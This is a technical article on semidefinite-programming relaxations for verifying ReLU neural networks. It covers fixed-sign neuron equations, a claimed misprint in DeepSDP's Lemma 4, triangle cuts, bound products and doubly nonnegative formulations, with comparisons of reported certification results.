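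The input box does not rule out the point $-2$, even though it lies outside $[-1,3]$, because the program imposes $(x+1)(3-x)\ge0$ only on average. The left-hand side is $3$ at $x=2$ and $-5$ at $x=-2$, and with the given probabilities the average is exactly zero. The inequality $z\le\tfrac34(x+1)$ does exclude the matrix, since it allows a mean output of at most $\tfrac98$ and the matrix has $\tfrac54$. It can exclude the matrix only because it is false at $x=-2$. Rearranged as $z-\tfrac34x\le\tfrac34$, the inequality also proves the true maximum directly.

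A gain from adding local constraints can therefore have two causes. In the example with $0.809$, the interval made up for global products that the program lacked. In the last example, the program lacked no global constraints, so the gain came from the local information. An experiment can distinguish the two causes only if its starting program already contains the global products.

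## ReLU neurons that never switch on the region

A ReLU is a straight line on either side of its kink at zero. If a neuron's pre-activation stays in $[1,3]$ for every permitted input, its output always equals its pre-activation. If it stays in $[-3,-1]$, the output is always zero. Both are fixed-sign neurons, and a neuron whose bounds allow both signs is unstable. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) defines stability more generally, calling a neuron of any type stable if its relaxation is exact on the interval. Every fixed-sign ReLU neuron meets this definition, but a tanh neuron with straight-line bounds meets it only if its interval is a single point, because the tanh curve has no straight piece.

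The local constraint for a fixed-sign neuron is an equation, $z=x$ or $z=0$. It needs stating because a lifted matrix can violate it even when the program contains the exact interval.

### A gap of one eighth

Let $x$ range over $[1,3]$ and maximise $z-x$, which is zero at every permitted input. Write $a=Y[x]$. The interval gives $Y[x^2]\le4a-3$, so by the second-moment formula

$$Y[z]-a\le\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{4a-3}-a\right).$$

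The right-hand side is largest at $a=1.75$, where it equals $0.125$. This value is attained by a lifted matrix whose entries are the moments of a ReLU with pre-activation $2$ with probability $\tfrac{15}{16}$ and $-2$ with probability $\tfrac1{16}$. The expression $(x-1)(3-x)$ is $1$ at $x=2$ and $-15$ at $x=-2$, so its average is zero and the interval constraint holds. The input-output pairs $(2,2)$ and $(-2,0)$ both lie on the ReLU graph, so no global constraint can exclude the matrix either.

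In multipliers, the best proof from the global constraints is

$$\tfrac18-(z-x)=\tfrac18(x-1)(3-x)-\tfrac12z(z-x)+\tfrac12\left(z-\tfrac12x-1\right)^2.$$

The true maximum has a much shorter proof:

$$0-(z-x)=(-1)\cdot(z-x).$$

On $[1,3]$ the ReLU is always active, so $z\ge x$ holds with equality and its multiplier may take either sign. The multiplier can then be $-1$, which the global inequality does not allow, and the certified bound drops to 0.

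For the inactive case, let $x$ range over $[-3,-1]$ and maximise $z$. Replacing $x$ by $-x$ and $z$ by $z-x$ turns this into the problem above, so the best upper bound from the global constraints is again $0.125$, now attained when $x$ has mean $-1.75$. Adding the equation $z=0$, with multiplier $-1$, lowers the bound to $0$.

For a general interval on one side of zero, with centre $m$ and half-width $r\le|m|$, the same calculation gives a gap of

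$$\frac{r^2}{4|m|}.$$

On $[9,11]$ the gap is only $0.025$. The gap is largest, at $r/4$, when the interval just touches zero, so the equations matter most for neurons that come close to switching.

A linear relaxation is exact on fixed-sign neurons because it replaces the ReLU with the correct line once the sign is certain. A semidefinite program without the equations can therefore be looser than a linear program on these neurons.

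### From the global lemma to the local one

Fazlyab and colleagues give DeepSDP's constraints for ReLU layers in two lemmas. Lemma 3 is global. Written out as a sum, it states that

$$\sum_i\big[\nu_i(z_i-x_i)+\eta_iz_i-\lambda_iz_i(z_i-x_i)\big]-\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,\Delta z\,(\Delta z-\Delta x)\ge0$$

for all pre-activations, where $\Delta x=x_i-x_j$ and $\Delta z=z_i-z_j$. The multipliers $\nu_i$, $\eta_i$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ must be nonnegative, and $\lambda_i$ can have either sign.

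Lemma 4 is local. It sorts the neurons into three groups according to their behaviour on the region:

| State on the region | $z\ge x$, multiplier $\nu$ | $z\ge0$, multiplier $\eta$ | Quadratic equation, multiplier $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | becomes $z=x$, either sign | unchanged, $\eta\ge0$ | $(z-x)^2=0$ |
| Always inactive | unchanged, $\nu\ge0$ | becomes $z=0$, either sign | $z^2=0$ |
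| Unstable | unchanged, $\nu\ge0$ | unchanged, $\eta\ge0$ | $z(z-x)=0$ |

The last column follows from the sector. An unstable neuron's sector lies between the lines $z=0$ and $z=x$. If the neuron has a fixed sign, both edges of the sector coincide with the line the neuron follows, so the product of the two factors becomes a square.

The constraints on pairs of neurons can also change. If both neurons are always active, then $\Delta z=\Delta x$, and if both are always inactive, then $\Delta z=0$. In either case the pairwise expression is zero, so $\lambda_{ij}$ may take either sign. If neuron $i$ is always active and neuron $j$ is always inactive, the expression equals $x_ix_j$, which is usually negative, so the constraint remains an inequality and $\lambda_{ij}$ must still be nonnegative.

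The verifier groups neurons by their bounds, obtained for example by interval propagation. A neuron is in the active group if its lower bound is at least zero and in the inactive group if its upper bound is negative. Lemma 4 uses the bounds only for this grouping, so the intervals $[1,3]$ and $[1,300]$ lead to the same constraints, and an unstable neuron's interval does not tighten its constraints.

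### An error in the printed matrix

Lemma 4 packs these constraints into a matrix, and the printed matrix does not match them. In the block for products of two outputs, Lemma 3 has

$$Q_{22}=-2\left(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T\right),$$

where $T$ contains the pair multipliers. In Fazlyab and colleagues' statement of Lemma 4 the same block is $-2T$, without the terms $\lambda_iz_i^2$. Their proof of the lemma includes those terms, so this is probably a misprint, but both preprint versions have it.

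The matrix printed in the lemma gives an invalid inequality. For an unstable neuron at $x=z=2$, with $\lambda=-1$ and every other multiplier zero, the correct expression is zero but the printed one is $-8$, so the inequality fails at a point on the graph. It also fails, with the same value, for an always-active neuron. Restricting $\lambda$ to nonnegative values would make the inequality valid but not useful. With a single unstable neuron, no choice of multipliers in the printed matrix proves any upper bound on $z$, because nothing offsets the linear term in $z$. For an always-inactive neuron, $\lambda$ disappears from the matrix. Using the block from Lemma 3 instead fixes these problems.

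The linear terms have a milder problem. For an always-active neuron, the printed matrix attaches both $\nu$ and $\eta$ to $z-x$, so the constraint $z\ge0$ is lost. For an always-inactive neuron, $z\ge x$ is lost in the same way. This can loosen the bound if nothing else in the program implies that the pre-activation has the right sign. In their companion paper on probabilistic verification, Fazlyab and colleagues list the changes for ordinary ReLU directly. Their list keeps both inequalities, but it also keeps $z(z-x)=0$ for every neuron and does not use the squares.

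### Equations or elimination

A verifier can also remove fixed-sign neurons from the network before it builds the program. It deletes neurons that are always inactive and replaces those that are always active with their pre-activations, which are affine functions of the previous layer. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) describes the same substitution in exact verifiers, and *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) turns it into a preprocessing step that produces a smaller network.

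With the squared equations, the semidefinite program gives the same bound either way. Let $d=z-x$ for an always-active neuron. The equation $(z-x)^2=0$ becomes $Y[d^2]=0$, and since $Y$ is positive semidefinite, every other variable $v$ satisfies

$$|Y[dv]|\le\sqrt{Y[d^2]\,Y[v^2]}=0.$$

Every product with $z$ therefore equals the corresponding product with $x$, so the row for $z$ duplicates the row for $x$. Removing it gives a feasible matrix for the smaller program, and copying it back gives a feasible matrix for the original. For an always-inactive neuron, $Y[z^2]=0$ makes the whole row zero. In both cases, the smaller program must keep any other constraints on the neuron, such as $x\ge0$, rewritten in the remaining variables.

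This equivalence needs exact arithmetic. A multiplier proof that relies on $dv=0$ can only approximate it, through

$$dv\le\theta v^2+\frac{1}{4\theta}d^2,$$

and the multiplier on $d^2$ grows without limit as $\theta$ shrinks. The equations also destroy strict feasibility, which can cause trouble for a solver.

The linear equation alone is weaker than elimination. It fixes the mean of $z-x$ but not its second moment. Suppose the input $x$ ranges over $[1,3]$ and let

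$$p=\max(0,x),\quad q=\max(0,4-x),\quad h=p+q-4,\quad z=\max(0,h).$$

Both first-layer neurons are always active, so $p+q=4$ and the output is always zero. Impose the three ReLU conditions on each neuron, together with the mean equations $Y[p]=Y[x]$ and $Y[q]=4-Y[x]$. The certified bound on $z$ is then $0.5$. A lifted matrix that attains it comes from

$$x=2+\xi,\qquad p=2+\tfrac12\xi+\rho,\qquad q=2-\tfrac12\xi+\rho,$$

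where $\xi$ and $\rho$ are uncorrelated, have mean zero, and have variances $1$ and $\tfrac14$. All the conditions hold on average, but $h=2\rho$ has variance 1, and the last neuron turns that variance into a positive mean.

The pair equations can also tighten the bound in this example. Given the mean equations, the pairwise expression for $p$ and $q$ reduces to $-Y[h^2]$. The inequality $-Y[h^2]\le0$ always holds, but setting the expression equal to 0 forces $Y[h^2]=0$ and lowers the bound from $0.5$ to 0. So the free sign of $\lambda_{ij}$ can matter in the companion paper's version. The pair equations are redundant once the program has the squared equations.

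Elimination can tighten the bounds for later layers, which the equations cannot do, if the verifier eliminates the neurons before computing those bounds. For example, if the bias is changed so that $h=p+q-3.5$, the true value of $h$ is always $0.5$. Interval propagation puts $p$ and $q$ in $[1,3]$ and $h$ in $[-1.5,2.5]$, so the last neuron looks unstable. Substituting $p=x$ and $q=4-x$ first cancels the $x$ terms, so propagation gives exactly $0.5$.

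How much the matrix shrinks depends on how much of it belongs to hidden neurons. For Raghunathan and colleagues' network with 784 pixels and 350 hidden neurons, the lifted matrix has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. If half the hidden neurons had a fixed sign, removing them would reduce the number of entries by 28 percent, to about 461,000.

### What DeepSDP's experiments measured

Fazlyab and colleagues used DeepSDP with these constraints in their comparison on ten-input random networks, whose average bounds appear in the earlier table. They drew all weights and biases from the same normal distribution and centred the input box on the all-ones vector with $\epsilon=0.2$. They do not state the layer width.

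DeepSDP's average bound was about 5 percent above the exact value with one hidden layer and about 24 percent above it with two. With five layers, its average bound was 18 percent below the lifted relaxation's, and DeepSDP was also faster, taking 165 seconds against 208. It was slower than the lifted relaxation with one or two layers.

These results don't measure the value of the local constraints, because every run began with interval bound propagation, which supplied the signs for Lemma 4, and the table has no column for DeepSDP with Lemma 3 alone. The local information may even have favoured the lifted relaxation, which includes the full intervals in the program as quadratic constraints.

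The other experiments do not compare the two lemmas directly. One compares DeepSDP with and without the pairwise constraints, on networks with ten neurons per layer. Fazlyab and colleagues' appendix adds plots for one-layer networks with 100, 500 and 1,000 neurons, and for a 500-neuron network at radii of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, all without pairwise constraints. A direct test would run the same networks twice, once with each lemma.

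The design allows a rough estimate of how often the local lemma applied in the first layer. For weights and biases with standard deviation $\sigma$, the centre of a first-layer interval has standard deviation $\sqrt{11}\,\sigma\approx3.3\sigma$. The half-width is $\epsilon$ times the sum of ten absolute weights, or about $1.6\sigma$ on average at $\epsilon=0.2$. If every half-width equalled this average, about 37 percent of the neurons would be unstable and 63 percent would have a fixed sign. The equations therefore applied to plenty of neurons, at least in that layer, though many of those neurons would have had only a small gap to close.

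### How many neurons have a fixed sign

The unstable share of the first layer grows with the input radius. In the estimate just given, it is about 19 percent at $\epsilon=0.1$, 37 percent at $0.2$ and 66 percent at $0.4$. At radius zero the input set is a single point, so every neuron has a fixed sign. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes how the number of unstable neurons rises in steps as the set grows, and rises quickly in large networks.

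A larger radius makes the equations more useful at each fixed-sign neuron but leaves fewer such neurons. First-layer intervals widen in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the gap $r^2/(4|m|)$ at each of these neurons grows with the square of the radius. At very small radii, the equations apply to almost every neuron but gain little at each, while at large radii they may apply to almost none. The benefit is likely to be greatest at intermediate radii, or in a network whose training keeps signs fixed over a wide region.

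Propagated intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so a verifier may fail to recognise fixed-sign (stable) neurons deep in the network. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* proves that deciding whether a ReLU neuron is stable is NP-hard, so finding all of them is not realistic. The paper instead uses CROWN bounds, which quickly detect enough stable neurons for a reasonably significant reduction in network size. Missing a stable neuron makes the verifier's bound looser, but the bound remains valid.

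The training method can greatly change the share of stable (fixed-sign) neurons. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that, for a model labelled M3 at a radius of 0.3, its own method kept more than 50 percent of neurons stable, while competing methods left almost none stable. However, this was also the setting in which verification could not confirm every property of the method's own network. A high share of stable neurons helps, but the remaining neurons can still prevent verification.

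*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) finds that the number of unstable neurons rises with the perturbation budget and falls with the margin between the classes. It treats that number as a good indicator of how loose a convex relaxation is, but notes that nobody can change the number while holding everything else in the network constant. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much an extra fixed-sign neuron tightens the relaxation.

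In the exact verifier in *Clip-and-Verify*, the worst-case search grows like $2^U$ with the number $U$ of unstable ReLU neurons, so fixing the sign of one more neuron halves it. A semidefinite program has no such search, but fixing a neuron's sign makes the program's matrix smaller and removes a source of slack.

A verifier can also create fixed-sign neurons by splitting the problem. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses the fact that a neuron may be stable on part of the input set even if it is unstable on the whole set. For the single ReLU on $[-1,3]$, the global constraints certified an upper bound of $\tfrac78$ on $z-\tfrac34x$. If the interval is split at zero, the objective becomes $\tfrac14x$ on $[0,3]$, where $z=x$, and $-\tfrac34x$ on $[-1,0]$, where $z=0$. Both have a maximum of $\tfrac34$, so the two programs together give the exact answer. However,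 splitting $k$ neurons in this way can require up to $2^k$ programs.

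## Intervals and cuts for ReLU neurons that can switch

An unstable ReLU neuron is not linear over its whole interval, so a single linear equation cannot replace it. Keeping one program and adding inequalities that hold over the whole interval takes less computation than splitting the interval.

### Intervals before and after the activation

The simplest such inequality is the interval constraint $(x-l)(u-x)\ge0$ on the pre-activation. An unstable neuron's output lies in $[0,u]$, so it also satisfies the interval constraint $z(u-z)\ge0$. Both constraints are local because the first fails when $x$ is outside $[l,u]$ and the second fails when $x>u$.

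Raghunathan and colleagues apply the output form to their hidden layers, as do the layer-based relaxations described below. DeepSDP uses neuron bounds only to identify neurons with a fixed sign. The program of Brown and colleagues contains no bounds on hidden neurons.

It matters less than one might think that the first group leaves out the pre-activation form. Let $t=\sum_jc_jv_j$ be a weighted sum of network variables, each of which has an interval constraint. Let $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ be the distances from the mean of $c_jv_j$ to the two ends of its range. The interval constraint on $v_j$ caps the variance of $c_jv_j$ at $\alpha_j\beta_j$. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so

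$$\mathrm{sd}(t)\le\sum_j\sqrt{\alpha_j\beta_j}\le\sqrt{\sum_j\alpha_j}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\beta_j},$$

where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sums on the right are the distances from the mean of $t$ to the ends of the interval $[L,U]$ that interval propagation gives for $t$. Squaring gives a variance of at most $(U-Y[t])(Y[t]-L)$, which is the interval constraint on $t$.

A pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, so if those outputs already have interval constraints, adding the propagated interval for the pre-activation changes nothing. A pre-activation interval can help only if it is tighter than the propagated one, which requires a more accurate method of bounding neurons.

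The converse fails in the worked example with $|x|$, where the lifted matrix gave the neuron $p=\max(0,x)$ a mean of zero and a second moment of $\tfrac12$. These values are compatible with the input interval $x\in[-1,1]$ but violate the output interval constraint $p(1-p)\ge0$.

### Where the interval constraint falls short

Take one neuron on $[-1,3]$ and suppose that the mean of $x$ is 0. The interval constraint allows $Y[x^2]=3$, so by the second-moment formula the output can be as large as

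$$Y[z]=\tfrac12\left(0+\sqrt3\right)\approx0.866.$$

The straight line joining the endpoints of the ReLU graph, $(-1,0)$ and $(3,3)$, has height $0.75$ at $x=0$. A linear relaxation uses this line as its upper bound on $z$, so at this point it is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, whose bound is about $0.866$. Adding the output interval doesn't tighten the semidefinite bound, because the matrix that attains it gives $z$ a second moment of $1.5$, below the interval's limit of $3\times0.866\approx2.6$.

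On $[-1,1]$ the two limits coincide. The interval constraint is $Y[x^2]\le1$ for every mean $a$ of $x$, and the semidefinite limit is $\tfrac12(a+1)$, which is the line.

For a general interval with $l<0<u$, the semidefinite limit is the curve

$$\tfrac12\left(a+\sqrt{(l+u)a-lu}\right).$$

It passes through both endpoints of the graph and bends downwards, so it never lies below the straight line. The largest difference between the two is

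$$\frac{(l+u)^2}{8(u-l)}.$$

On $[-1,3]$ this difference is $\tfrac18$, the gap found for $z-\tfrac34x$ at the start. The difference depends on how asymmetric the interval is. It is $0.225$ on $[-4,1]$ and zero on any symmetric interval, regardless of width.

The slack arises because the matrix that attains $0.866$ corresponds to pre-activations outside the interval. Its entries are the moments of a ReLU whose pre-activation is $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with equal probability, and $-\sqrt3$ is below the lower limit of $-1$. Write $z^-=z-x$ for the amount by which the pre-activation falls below zero. On the interval, $z^-$ lies between 0 and 1, so its square is at most $z^-$, and its second moment can't exceed its mean. In the matrix, the mean is $0.866$ and the second moment is $1.5$.

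This suggests putting an interval on $z^-$ as well as on $z$. With both, the straight line follows:

$$1-\frac zu-\frac{z^-}{|l|}=\left(1-\frac zu-\frac{z^-}{|l|}\right)^2+\frac{z(u-z)}{u^2}+\frac{z^-(|l|-z^-)}{l^2}-\frac{2zz^-}{u|l|}.$$

On the right, the first term is a square, the next two are interval constraints and the last is zero. The left-hand side is therefore nonnegative, and rearranging it gives

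$$z\le\frac{u}{u-l}(x-l).$$

The usual semidefinite programs have an interval on $z$ but none on $z^-$. For them the straight line is new information.

### The triangle cut in a layer-based relaxation

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) adds this inequality to the lifted relaxation for every neuron. It is called the triangle cut because it gives the third side of the triangle from the linear relaxation. It is local because it fails outside $[l,u]$.

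They prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight as those from the lifted and linear relaxations, and it can be strictly tighter than both. This happens when the two-neuron network with true maximum 2 is placed next to a separate neuron on $[-1,3]$ and the sum of their objectives is maximised. The true maximum is $2.75$. The linear relaxation gives $3+0.75=3.75$, the lifted relaxation gives $2.414+0.875\approx3.29$, and the two together give $2.414+0.75\approx3.16$.

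For a fixed-sign neuron, the cut reduces to $z\le0$ if the neuron is always inactive and $z\le x$ if it is always active. An inactive neuron drops out of the matrix because its output interval is $[0,0]$ and its second moment must be zero. Batten and colleagues remove these neurons but keep the always-active ones, for which the cut gives only the mean equation $Y[z]=Y[x]$. This is the weaker of the two equations, so their program can still have the gap of $0.5$ from the example with $p+q=4$ if the last neuron's interval comes from interval propagation.

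Batten and colleagues' second change is meant to make the program faster to solve. Each constraint involves at most two adjacent layers, so they replace the single lifted matrix with a chain of smaller ones, each holding the constant 1 and two adjacent layers. Neighbouring matrices in the chain share a layer and must agree on all of that layer's means and second moments. By a theorem on sparse positive semidefinite matrices, the chain gives the same bound as the single matrix.

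For a network with 784 input pixels and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the single matrix has 1,285 rows, while the chain has one matrix with 885 rows and four with 201, before any neurons are dropped. The chain needs many equations to make its matrices agree, so in practice the software merges some layers to balance matrix size against the number of equations. The equivalence between the two forms also limits which constraints can be added later, because constraints that link distant layers, such as DeepSDP's pairwise constraints across layers, do not fit into the chain.

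### What the triangle cut contributes

The cleanest test uses a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons that Batten and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. They ran all the relaxations at radii from 0.01 to 0.05. At radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the lifted relaxation certified fewer images than the linear program and took longer, while the semidefinite program with the triangle cut certified more than either. Since the chain of matrices does not change the bound, the cut must account for the gain, provided both semidefinite programs used the same neuron bounds. The weakness seen on one neuron therefore also occurs in trained networks.

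The table below shows three of the verifiers they compared on larger networks, using the first 100 test images. The linear program is the triangle relaxation. "Means only" is a faster version of the chain, in which adjacent matrices must agree on the means of the shared layer but not on its second moments. The attack column gives the share of images that a standard attack failed to break, which no sound verifier can exceed. In the network names, $6\times100$ stands for five hidden layers of 100 neurons.

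| Network | Radius | Attack | Linear | Means only | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94% | 65% | 72% (81 s) | 91% (160 s) |
| $6\times100$ | 0.026 | 91% | 21% | 24% (31 s) | 75% (545 s) |
| $9\times100$ | 0.026 | 86% | 18% | 18% (39 s) | 35% (470 s) |
| $6\times200$ | 0.015 | 96% | 30% | 33% (89 s) | 92% (2,133 s) |
| $9\times200$ | 0.015 | 91% | 27% | 27% (131 s) | 42% (1,874 s) |

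The programs in the two semidefinite columns have the same local constraints. Dropping the agreement on second moments lowers the verified share on $6\times200$ from 92 to 33 percent, barely above the linear program's share. Intervals and triangle cuts therefore help little in deep networks unless the program carries the second moments from layer to layer.

MLP-Adv is the adversarially trained network on which Raghunathan and colleagues left 18 percent of images uncertified. The rise from 82 to 91 percent can't be attributed to the cut alone. Batten and colleagues took the 82 percent from the 2018 paper instead of running the earlier semidefinite program on their own 100 images. They also computed neuron bounds by symbolic interval propagation, which tracks how the neurons depend on the input and usually gives tighter bounds than plain intervals.

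Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023) give a fuller comparison, again on 100 images, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. The fourth column of the next table adds their own cuts and a search that splits the problem. $\beta$-CROWN is a fast member of the CROWN family that splits neurons into cases. Times are solver seconds per image.

| Network | Lifted relaxation | With triangle cut | With their cuts and splitting | $\beta$-CROWN |
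|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 82% (12,079 s) | 91% (2,036 s) | 92% (2,161 s) | 88% (8 s) |
| MLP-SDP | 80% (43,156 s) | 84% (6,643 s) | 84% (6,800 s) | 76% (65 s) |
| $6\times100$ | 52% (6,760 s) | 75% (1,034 s) | 80% (1,379 s) | 78% (238 s) |
| $9\times100$ | 22% (2,148 s) | 35% (446 s) | 47% (625 s) | 69% (461 s) |
| $6\times200$ | 76% (25,850 s) | 92% (3,180 s) | 93% (3,875 s) | 84% (190 s) |

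On the three deeper networks, the program with the triangle cut gains 13 to 23 percentage points. It also runs five to eight times faster because it uses a chain of smaller matrices and leaves out inactive neurons.

It is less certain that the cut accounts for the whole gain. Lan and colleagues state where the neuron bounds for their own method came from, but not whether the lifted relaxation used the same ones. Their baseline results also differ from those of Batten and colleagues. Their linear program certified 7 percent of images on MLP-Adv and 6 percent on MLP-SDP, against 65 and 35 percent in the earlier paper. The result of a linear relaxation depends only on the network, the input set and the neuron bounds, so the two groups must have set up the problem differently, and the figures in their tables are not directly comparable.

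$\beta$-CROWN (last column), which ran on a graphics card, was faster than the semidefinite programs on all but one of these networks and certified far more images on $9\times100$. The semidefinite programs certified more images on MLP-Adv, MLP-SDP and $6\times200$.

### Products of bounds

The triangle cut limits the mean of an output, but few of the constraints so far involve the matrix entries for products of two different neurons. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) constrains these entries by multiplying bounds, just as the global products are formed from nonnegative terms. Optimisation researchers call this the reformulation-linearisation technique.

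Let $z$ be an unstable neuron's output, with range $[0,u]$, and let $y$ be a variable in the previous layer with range $[l_y,u_y]$. Three products link the layers:

$$z(y-l_y)\ge0,\qquad z(u_y-y)\ge0,\qquad(u-z)(y-l_y)\ge0.$$

All three need neuron bounds and are local, except that the first product holds globally when $y$ is the output of an unstable neuron, because then $l_y=0$ and the product is $zy\ge0$.

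Further products link neurons within a layer. One multiplies the triangle cut for neuron $j$ by the output of neuron $k$:

$$z_k\left(\frac{u_j}{u_j-l_j}(x_j-l_j)-z_j\right)\ge0.$$

For $k=j$, this inequality only repeats the output interval constraint, because replacing $z_jx_j$ by $z_j^2$ turns its left-hand side into a positive multiple of $z_j(u_j-z_j)$. For two different neurons, it is a local constraint that the layer-based relaxation lacks.

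Lan and colleagues' program includes many local products but omits two useful global ones, $z_jz_k\ge0$ and $(z_j-x_j)(z_k-x_k)\ge0$. They argue that positive semidefiniteness implies the second, and that positive semidefiniteness and the output intervals together imply the first. This is true for $j=k$ but not for two different neurons. In the two-neuron network, the lifted matrix that gives the bound of $2.41$ is positive semidefinite and satisfies every output interval and triangle cut, but its value for $(z_1-x_1)(z_2-x_2)$ is $-0.21$.

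The number of products is the main obstacle. For the network with 784 pixels and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formulas give more than a million inequalities, of which 355,200 link adjacent layers. They use only those that link layers, and add them in rounds. In each round, they add products for every neuron with the inputs that have the largest weights, and the program stops as soon as it certifies the image. In an example with two inputs whose weights are $0.5$ and $-1$, the products for the second input alone shrink the feasible region almost as much as the products for both.

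The reported certified share rose from 35 to 70 percent on a network with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0 to 82 percent on one with about 10,000. The smaller network is probably $9\times100$, where the layer-based relaxation had reached 35 percent. If so, products of bounds closed about two thirds of the gap to the attack limit of 86 percent. Each round adds both global and local products, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain came from knowing the region.

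*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) uses the same kind of product to bound the worst-case error of networks that approximate the equations of an electricity grid. The input set is the grid's whole operating range, so the neuron bounds are wide and the plain semidefinite bound is very loose. Multiplying every pair of the $k$ linear constraints would give $k^2$ products, so this paper also adds them step by step. On grids with 14 to 200 nodes, the resulting bounds were often far tighter than those from Gurobi, a commercial exact solver. This comparison tests the whole procedure, not the effect of the products alone.

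### Intervals on combinations of neurons

The cuts in the fourth column of the second table start from the question of where the ReLU equation loses exactness. For a neuron with weights $w$, previous-layer outputs $y$ and bias $b$, the equation is $z(z-w^\top y-b)=0$. Its quadratic part has one positive and one negative eigenvalue,

$$\tfrac12\left(1\pm\sqrt{1+\|w\|^2}\right).$$

A positive semidefinite matrix can make second moments too large but never too small. Along the direction of the positive eigenvalue, excess second moment does no harm, because it only makes the equation harder to satisfy. Along the direction of the negative eigenvalue it can compensate for an output that is too high. That direction corresponds to the combination

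$$t=z+\frac{w^\top y}{\sqrt{1+\|w\|^2}-1}.$$

If the program could require $Y[t^2]=Y[t]^2$ for every neuron, it would be exact, as Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio prove. But this condition is not convex. They replace it by the line joining the ends of the parabola over the range $[L,U]$ of $t$,

$$Y[t^2]\le(L+U)Y[t]-LU,$$

which is the interval constraint on $t$. The eigenvectors depend only on the weights, but $L$ and $U$ depend on the region, so the cut is local.

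The cut may add nothing by itself. $L$ and $U$ are the smallest and largest values of $t$ that the neuron bounds allow. If the paper computes them by letting each neuron range over its interval independently, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above applies, and the intervals on the individual neurons already imply the cut. The paper's theorem is consistent with this, since it states only that the cut cannot loosen the bound.

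Their search, however, halves the interval of one combination $t$ and solves a program for each half. In each half, the maximum variance the constraint allows is a quarter of the original, a bound that no interval on a single neuron implies. Together, the cuts and this search raised the share on $9\times100$ from 35 to 47 percent and changed little elsewhere. They did not test the cuts without the search, so the gain may well be due entirely to the splitting.

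Other papers choose the combinations differently. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) also approximates the missing upper limit on second moments by such lines, and adds them in rounds. Each round requires solving the full lifted relaxation again, which makes the method hard to use on large networks. *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) builds its combinations from always-active neurons. For all but the last matrix in the chain, the neurons' own equations fix the value of the combination, and the new constraint sets its variance to zero. In effect, this restores the squared equation that the layer-based relaxation leaves out for such neurons, but for the combination as a whole rather than for each neuron.

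The "valid cuts" in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* are DeepSDP's pairwise constraints, which hold for every pre-activation rather than only within an interval. The paper proves that DeepSDP is exact without them for one hidden layer when there is a single neuron, when the input set is an ellipsoid, or when the input set is a box and the weight matrix is diagonal. Each case has further conditions, which matter even for a single neuron. If $x$ ranges over $[-5,1]$, the global constraints and the input interval allow an output of $1.125$, although the true maximum is 1. For an input interval $[l,u]$, the program finds the correct maximum of the output $z$ only if $|l|\le3u$. Adding either an output interval or a triangle cut would give the correct maximum for $[-5,1]$.

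### The completely positive formulation

All these cuts remove matrices that no mixture of real network runs could produce. Brown and colleagues describe exactly which matrices would remain if one removed all such matrices.

They first write each pre-activation as $x=z-z^-$, where $z$ and $z^-$ are nonnegative and $zz^-=0$. They then turn each inequality that describes the input set into an equation with a nonnegative slack variable, such as $x-l=s$ with $s\ge0$. Every variable is now nonnegative, and all the other constraints are equations.

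The second step lifts the problem to a matrix variable. A matrix is positive semidefinite if it is a sum of matrices $vv^\top$, and completely positive if the vectors $v$ can be chosen with only nonnegative entries. Requiring the lifted matrix to be completely positive makes the program exact, but even checking whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The cheapest relaxation keeps two consequences of complete positivity: the matrix is positive semidefinite, and none of its entries is negative. Such matrices are called doubly nonnegative. The sets are nested,

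$$\text{completely positive}\subseteq\text{doubly nonnegative}\subseteq\text{positive semidefinite},$$

so the doubly nonnegative bound lies between the exact value and the lifted relaxation's.

The entries that must be nonnegative stand for products of two variables. Those that involve only $z$ and $z^-$ are the global products from earlier. But the slacks of the input set are variables too, and products with them are local. For a single neuron on $[l,u]$, two of these products are

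$$z^-(x-l)=z^-(|l|-z^-)\ge0,\qquad z(u-x)=z(u-z)\ge0,$$

where $zz^-=0$ gives the equalities. They are precisely the two intervals from which the triangle cut follows.

The same holds for every neuron in the first hidden layer, however many inputs it has. Its distances $x-l$ and $u-x$ from the propagated lower and upper limits are both sums of input slacks with nonnegative weights. Adding triangle cuts with propagated bounds to the first layer therefore cannot improve a doubly nonnegative program, as long as the equations that define the slacks also hold in squared form, as they do in the usual construction. Neuron bounds could still tighten the program in deeper layers, because it has no slack variable for the upper limit of a hidden neuron.

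### How much of the gap nonnegativity closes

In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) compared the relaxations' bounds with exact bounds from mixed-integer programming on small, random ReLU networks with two inputs. They varied the width and depth, using 100 networks per configuration. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the lifted relaxation became steadily looser as the networks grew.

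The lifted relaxation in this comparison has no intervals on hidden neurons, so the experiment measures how much nonnegativity tightens a weak relaxation. A program with intervals and triangle cuts would have left a smaller gap to close. Zhang and colleagues report that Brown and colleagues had already found the doubly nonnegative bound tighter than the DeepSDP and layer-based bounds, again on small networks.

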